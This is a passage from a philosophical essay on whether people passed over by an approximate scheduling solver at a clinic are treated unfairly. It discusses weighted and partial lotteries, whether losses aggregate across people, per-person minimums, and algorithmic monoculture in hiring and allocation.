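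A's and C's claims are not exactly equal. For unequal claims, Broome proposes a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case where one person needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger. Even a one-in-a-thousand risk that the second person gets the medicine seems wrong. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a draw there, because the unfairness of the wrong result would be too great. He imagines two workers who finish a job early, so one of them can go home. If one did far more of the work, a draw that sent the other home would seem unfair to Piller. If one did only slightly more, he thinks a weighted draw is a good way to decide.

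Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt even this. They suggest that fairness may require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim, and point out that Broome offers no argument against this beyond finding it implausible. They add that a lottery can be less fair than no lottery. If the fair chances are 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first person outright comes closer to them than a coin toss does. This is a good warning about badly weighted lotteries, but it does not justify a fixed choice at the clinic, where the fair chances are close to even and a fixed choice is about as far from them as possible.

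*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes a partial lottery that meets Hooker's objection. If 400 people apply for 100 places, the 50 with the strongest claims get places outright, and the next 100 enter a weighted draw for the other 50, so nobody with a very strong claim can lose to somebody with a very weak one.

One test of a partial lottery used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, with places for a quarter of them. The aim was to choose people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When places went to those with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of the people chosen met that description, and the partial lottery lowered this share by 0.8%. A second design trained eleven versions of the model on different samples of the data. People chosen by every version got a place, and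 the others had a chance that depended on how many versions chose them. With one type of model, this design assigned 32% of the places by lottery and lowered the share only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

Some critics say that nobody can measure claims precisely enough to weight a lottery. Jain and colleagues answer that every formula for sharing out scarce goods has this problem, including those that add up benefits.

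### Whether losses add up across people

The argument from the total lets the gains of C and D cancel the losses of A and B. Several philosophers have denied that gains and losses to different people combine like this. John Taurek argued in 1977 that nobody suffers the sum of several people's losses, and he would toss a coin between saving one person and saving five. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician painfully trapped by equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks the viewers' small losses don't add up to a reason to leave him there, however many viewers there are. Broome refuses to add up claims when judging fairness but allows it when deciding what to do overall.

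Comparing people one at a time favours the clinic's optimum, because the largest loss is A's 60 if the clinic treats C and D, and C's 50 if it treats A and B. But the comparison can also favour a suboptimal answer. Suppose another clinic could use its hours to give one patient a benefit of 60 or to give 61 patients a benefit of 1 each. The second option has the higher total, so a solver that returned the first would have a gap of 1.6%. Anyone who agrees with Scanlon about the technician would probably think the solver had found the better answer by accident.

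People who reject the total as the standard therefore can't complain that an approximate solver fell short of the best total. Their objection would be to maximizing the total at all, and it would apply equally to an exact solver.

### A minimum for each person

Simon's rule sets a separate minimum for each component, so it can be applied without adding outcomes together. If the components are people, a solution is satisfactory only when each person's outcome reaches a set level. Simon called a group decision of this kind "viable". A guarantee that bounds only the total cannot ensure that everyone reaches that level.

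Whether the clinic owes anyone such a minimum depends on the kind of claim its applicants have. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, distinguish two kinds. In one example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 would satisfy their claims in equal proportion, as would paying them 5 and 15. But each is entitled to full repayment whatever the other gets, so both have a complaint even if they receive 10 and 30. Wintein and Heilmann call these claims absolute. In the other example, Anna worked on a project one day a week and Beta three, and the project is worth 20. If Anna gets 5, she has her fair share and no complaint.

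If a public health service has promised treatment to everyone who needs it, A's claim is like Abram's. The optimal schedule would then fail C and D just as the approximate one fails A and B, and all four should complain about the budget rather than the solver. If the clinic is a charity sharing out whatever time its volunteers can give, A's claim is more like Anna's, and the charity owes A a fair share or, since it cannot split a treatment, perhaps a fair chance of being treated.

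No schedule gives all four applicants some benefit, and lowering one applicant's minimum to zero would leave that person with no guaranteed benefit. Simon's other remedy is to look for more options. Here, that would mean finding ten more hours or another clinic that will take two patients.

The operator could instead set a minimum on each person's chance of treatment, using the even draw from the previous section to give everyone a one-half chance. This promises much less than Simon's rule, which rejects any action that could have an unsatisfactory outcome. Every draw at the clinic fails his test because it leaves two people untreated. A chance comes closer to a guarantee when people can try again. Someone who enters five separate draws with a one-half chance each time has a 3% chance of losing all five. That is some comfort, but only to patients who can wait five months.

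A lottery also makes everyone in it wait and worry. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, consider a harm that must fall on one of 100 people. Choosing Bob in advance seems blatantly unfair to him, while an equal lottery frightens everybody. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If they react to a 1% risk as if it were 5%, and to a 50% risk as if it were 45%, the perceived risks in the equal lottery add up to five harms, and those in a coin toss between two people add up to 0.9.

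Heidari and colleagues' model predicts that people will prefer to put the risk on a small group, none of whom is certain to suffer. The American military draft moved in this direction when it began calling up men by age group, so that they would not spend eight years in uncertainty. When there are several benefits to hand out, the arrangement that feels best guarantees a benefit to some people and gives everyone else a small chance, much like a partial lottery. The model describes how people react, and Heidari and colleagues explicitly do not recommend policies based on it.

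### Who sets the standard

If Simon's house seller sets the acceptance price too low, the seller bears the loss and may aim higher next time. At the clinic, the operator chooses a tolerance of 3%, but A bears the loss. The operator sees a small gap in a report, which gives it no reason to tighten the tolerance. Simon's case for satisficing rests on the limits of the person who chooses, and it doesn't explain why someone else should bear the losses they cause.

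The operator's best answer is that the applicants would have agreed to the tolerance beforehand. Suppose people had to choose a policy without knowing which of the four applicants they would be. Each could expect a quarter of the total, or 24.75 with the best schedule and 24.5 with the approximate one. If finding the best schedule took even a little staff time, they would have good reason to accept the approximation.

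Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan argue that an applicant had a chance before anyone knew what the program would do, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance when the season began. Both replies work only if nobody could have predicted who would lose, so they fail for people who could have foreseen their own loss.

### Three versions of the clinic

Suppose four new applicants, with the same needs and benefits as A, B, C and D, come to the clinic every month for a year. The table compares four ways of choosing among them.

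| Method | Months in which the clinic treats A and B | Months in which it treats C and D | Total benefit for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum every month | 12 | 0 | 1,188 |
| One random miss | 11 | 1 | 1,187 |
| Fixed order, shortest treatments first | 0 | 12 | 1,176 |
| Coin toss every month, on average | 6 | 6 | 1,182 |

With a single random miss, A and B lose their places in one month out of twelve, and nobody could have known which month. The argument from prior agreement works well here. That month's A has had bad luck, and it is hard to see how the clinic wronged them.

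In the second version, the solver always considers short treatments first and stops at a tolerance of 3%. It starts with B, C and D, finds that C and D are good enough, and never considers A. People who need six hours go without treatment all year, though the total is only 1% below the best. Someone who knows that they need six hours would not have agreed to this, and they never had a chance of being treated. Their complaint is strongest in this version, because they are left out only because of the order in which the solver considers treatments.

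An exact solver would leave out C and D every month instead. The clinic's reason would be a difference of one unit in the total, which is tiny beside what C and D would lose. Hedden and Raghavan describe a test from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, under which people whom a system always excludes can reasonably reject it if a feasible alternative with only small drawbacks would reduce the exclusion without just moving it to somebody else. Replacing the fixed order with an exact solver fails this test because it only moves the exclusion. The monthly coin toss passes, and it reduces the year's benefit by 0.5%.

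Such a pattern may raise legal questions if the people it excludes mostly belong to one protected group. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Allocation Multiplicity* that in American cases about jobs, credit or housing, a defendant can justify a practice by business necessity but may still lose if the plaintiffs find a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. Such alternatives should be common when many solutions are about equally good. For example, there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants. But running a slightly different program may not be enough to find a fairer choice. In a health-care case study, Jain and colleagues tried many equally good prediction models and still missed many of the less discriminatory selections, partly because all the models rated some qualified people as risky.

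In the third version, the solver stopped at C and D, and ten more minutes would have found A and B.

### What hardness excuses

An operator can't have a duty to find the best schedule if nobody could find it in time. The third clinic doesn't have that excuse, because ten minutes would have been enough and the letters to applicants could surely have waited.

The operator was careless with a decision that mattered a great deal to four people, including C and D, who happened to benefit. Weighing ten minutes of computer time against A's loss of 60 is the wrong way to measure this fault, because C and D would have lost 98 between them if the solver had kept going, and the net gain would have been 1.

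The difficulty of a problem also doesn't excuse a bad way of choosing among the solutions the operator can find. For the kidney pools in the previous section, finding other good plans and setting up a fair draw among them took a few seconds. Difficulty can explain why a clinic missed A once, but it seldom explains why the clinic always takes the first acceptable schedule.

A may have a different complaint if the clinic announced one rule and applied another. Suppose its leaflet promised to treat the group with the greatest total benefit, but the clinic used a heuristic that can choose a different group, and A would have had a place under the announced rule. A could make this complaint even if the announced rule were unfair. The complaint is strongest if A relied on the leaflet, perhaps by turning down a place elsewhere.

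The clinic could avoid it by publishing how its program chooses a schedule, including the search order or the draw. Announcing only that it accepts any schedule within 3% of the best would not be enough, because both pairs pass that test and an applicant would learn nothing about who gets treated. Under the fixed order, people who need six hours would learn from the notice that they will never get a place. They would still have a complaint about the rule, but they would at least know to make it.

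### Arbitrary once or arbitrary everywhere

Some researchers say that picking one of many equally good models is arbitrary, and unfair to the people another model would have favoured. Jain and colleagues disagree in *Allocation Multiplicity*. They follow Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who consider a choice arbitrary only if it fails to serve the chooser's own purposes. Picking one of several equally good models can't be arbitrary in that sense, but it can still be unfair because it overrides people's claims or because many decision-makers repeat it.

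Creel and Hellman go further, arguing that an isolated arbitrary decision generally wrongs nobody. A firm that hires by handwriting may be foolish, but it has no duty to its applicants to pursue profit efficiently. On their view, the moral problem begins when the same arbitrary criterion shuts a person out of much of the job market. This is plausible for a private firm but less convincing for a public clinic, whose patients already have claims on it, so even one careless allocation can fail them.

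There is now some evidence of repeated exclusion. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied applicants who faced screening algorithms from a single vendor at several employers. Of those who applied for 10 positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all 10, which is more than chance would produce. The paper estimates that an applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

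Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm does not change how many people end up without one. When one firm hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the top candidate for the next firm. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates. Any given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if they rank separately, which is a third in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second clinic with ten hours would treat A and B if it ran the first clinic's program on the remaining applicants.

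The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Jain and colleagues (2024) measure the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down, without removing earlier winners from the pool. Suppose ten programmes each accept a quarter of the same applicants. If they all rank people identically, 75% get nothing, but if each draws independently and gives everyone an equal chance, only 5.6% do. Jain and colleagues' count is right if one person can collect several of the goods, such as small grants or training courses, while Hedden and Raghavan's is right for jobs and kidneys, where one is usually enough.

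Interviews are harder to classify because a strong candidate can have ten of them, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an interview is worth much unless it leads to a job. The hiring data cover recommendations at the screening stage, so they show that some applicants struggle to reach a human recruiter at all, but not that shared algorithms leave more people unemployed.

A shared program might still leave out the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this too, because any decent algorithm will respond when candidates gain experience or qualifications. They add that when claims rest on need, a person who receives the good usually needs it less afterwards, so someone else then has the strongest claim.

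At the clinic, this works only if the objective accounts for the wait. Suppose A, whom the clinic passed over in January, applies again in February with three new applicants like B, C and D. With the same figures as before, the solver stops at C and D again. If the clinic adds 2 to A's benefit for having waited, the upper bound rises from 100 to 102. The total of 98 for C and D is then about 4% below the bound, so the solver keeps searching and reaches A and B. A solver that stops at a time limit instead of a tolerance might still miss that pair.
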